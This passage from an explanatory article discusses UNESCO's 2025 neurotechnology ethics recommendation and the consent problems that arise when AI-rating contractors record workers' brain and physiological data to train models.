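The broadest international standard is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025. It covers brain recordings, as well as heart rate, skin conductance and eye tracking when these can reveal mental states. It says that workers should opt in individually, be free to withdraw at any time, and decide jointly with the employer whether to introduce the technology. It also says that employers should not share the data outside the business without explicit approval, which would affect the contractors that collect ratings for AI developers. Neurotechnology at work should, under the Recommendation, promote workers' own health, well-being, privacy and safety. Read strictly,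 that leaves little room for recording raters to improve a product. But Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the text isn't legally binding, so its effect depends on whether governments turn it into law.

Informed consent would be difficult even with a willing rater and a careful employer. Donoso expects future discoveries to reveal new information in existing brain recordings, and counts this as an advantage. But a rater who consents today would be agreeing to disclose things that nobody can yet list. Withdrawing later would be only partly effective, because deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.
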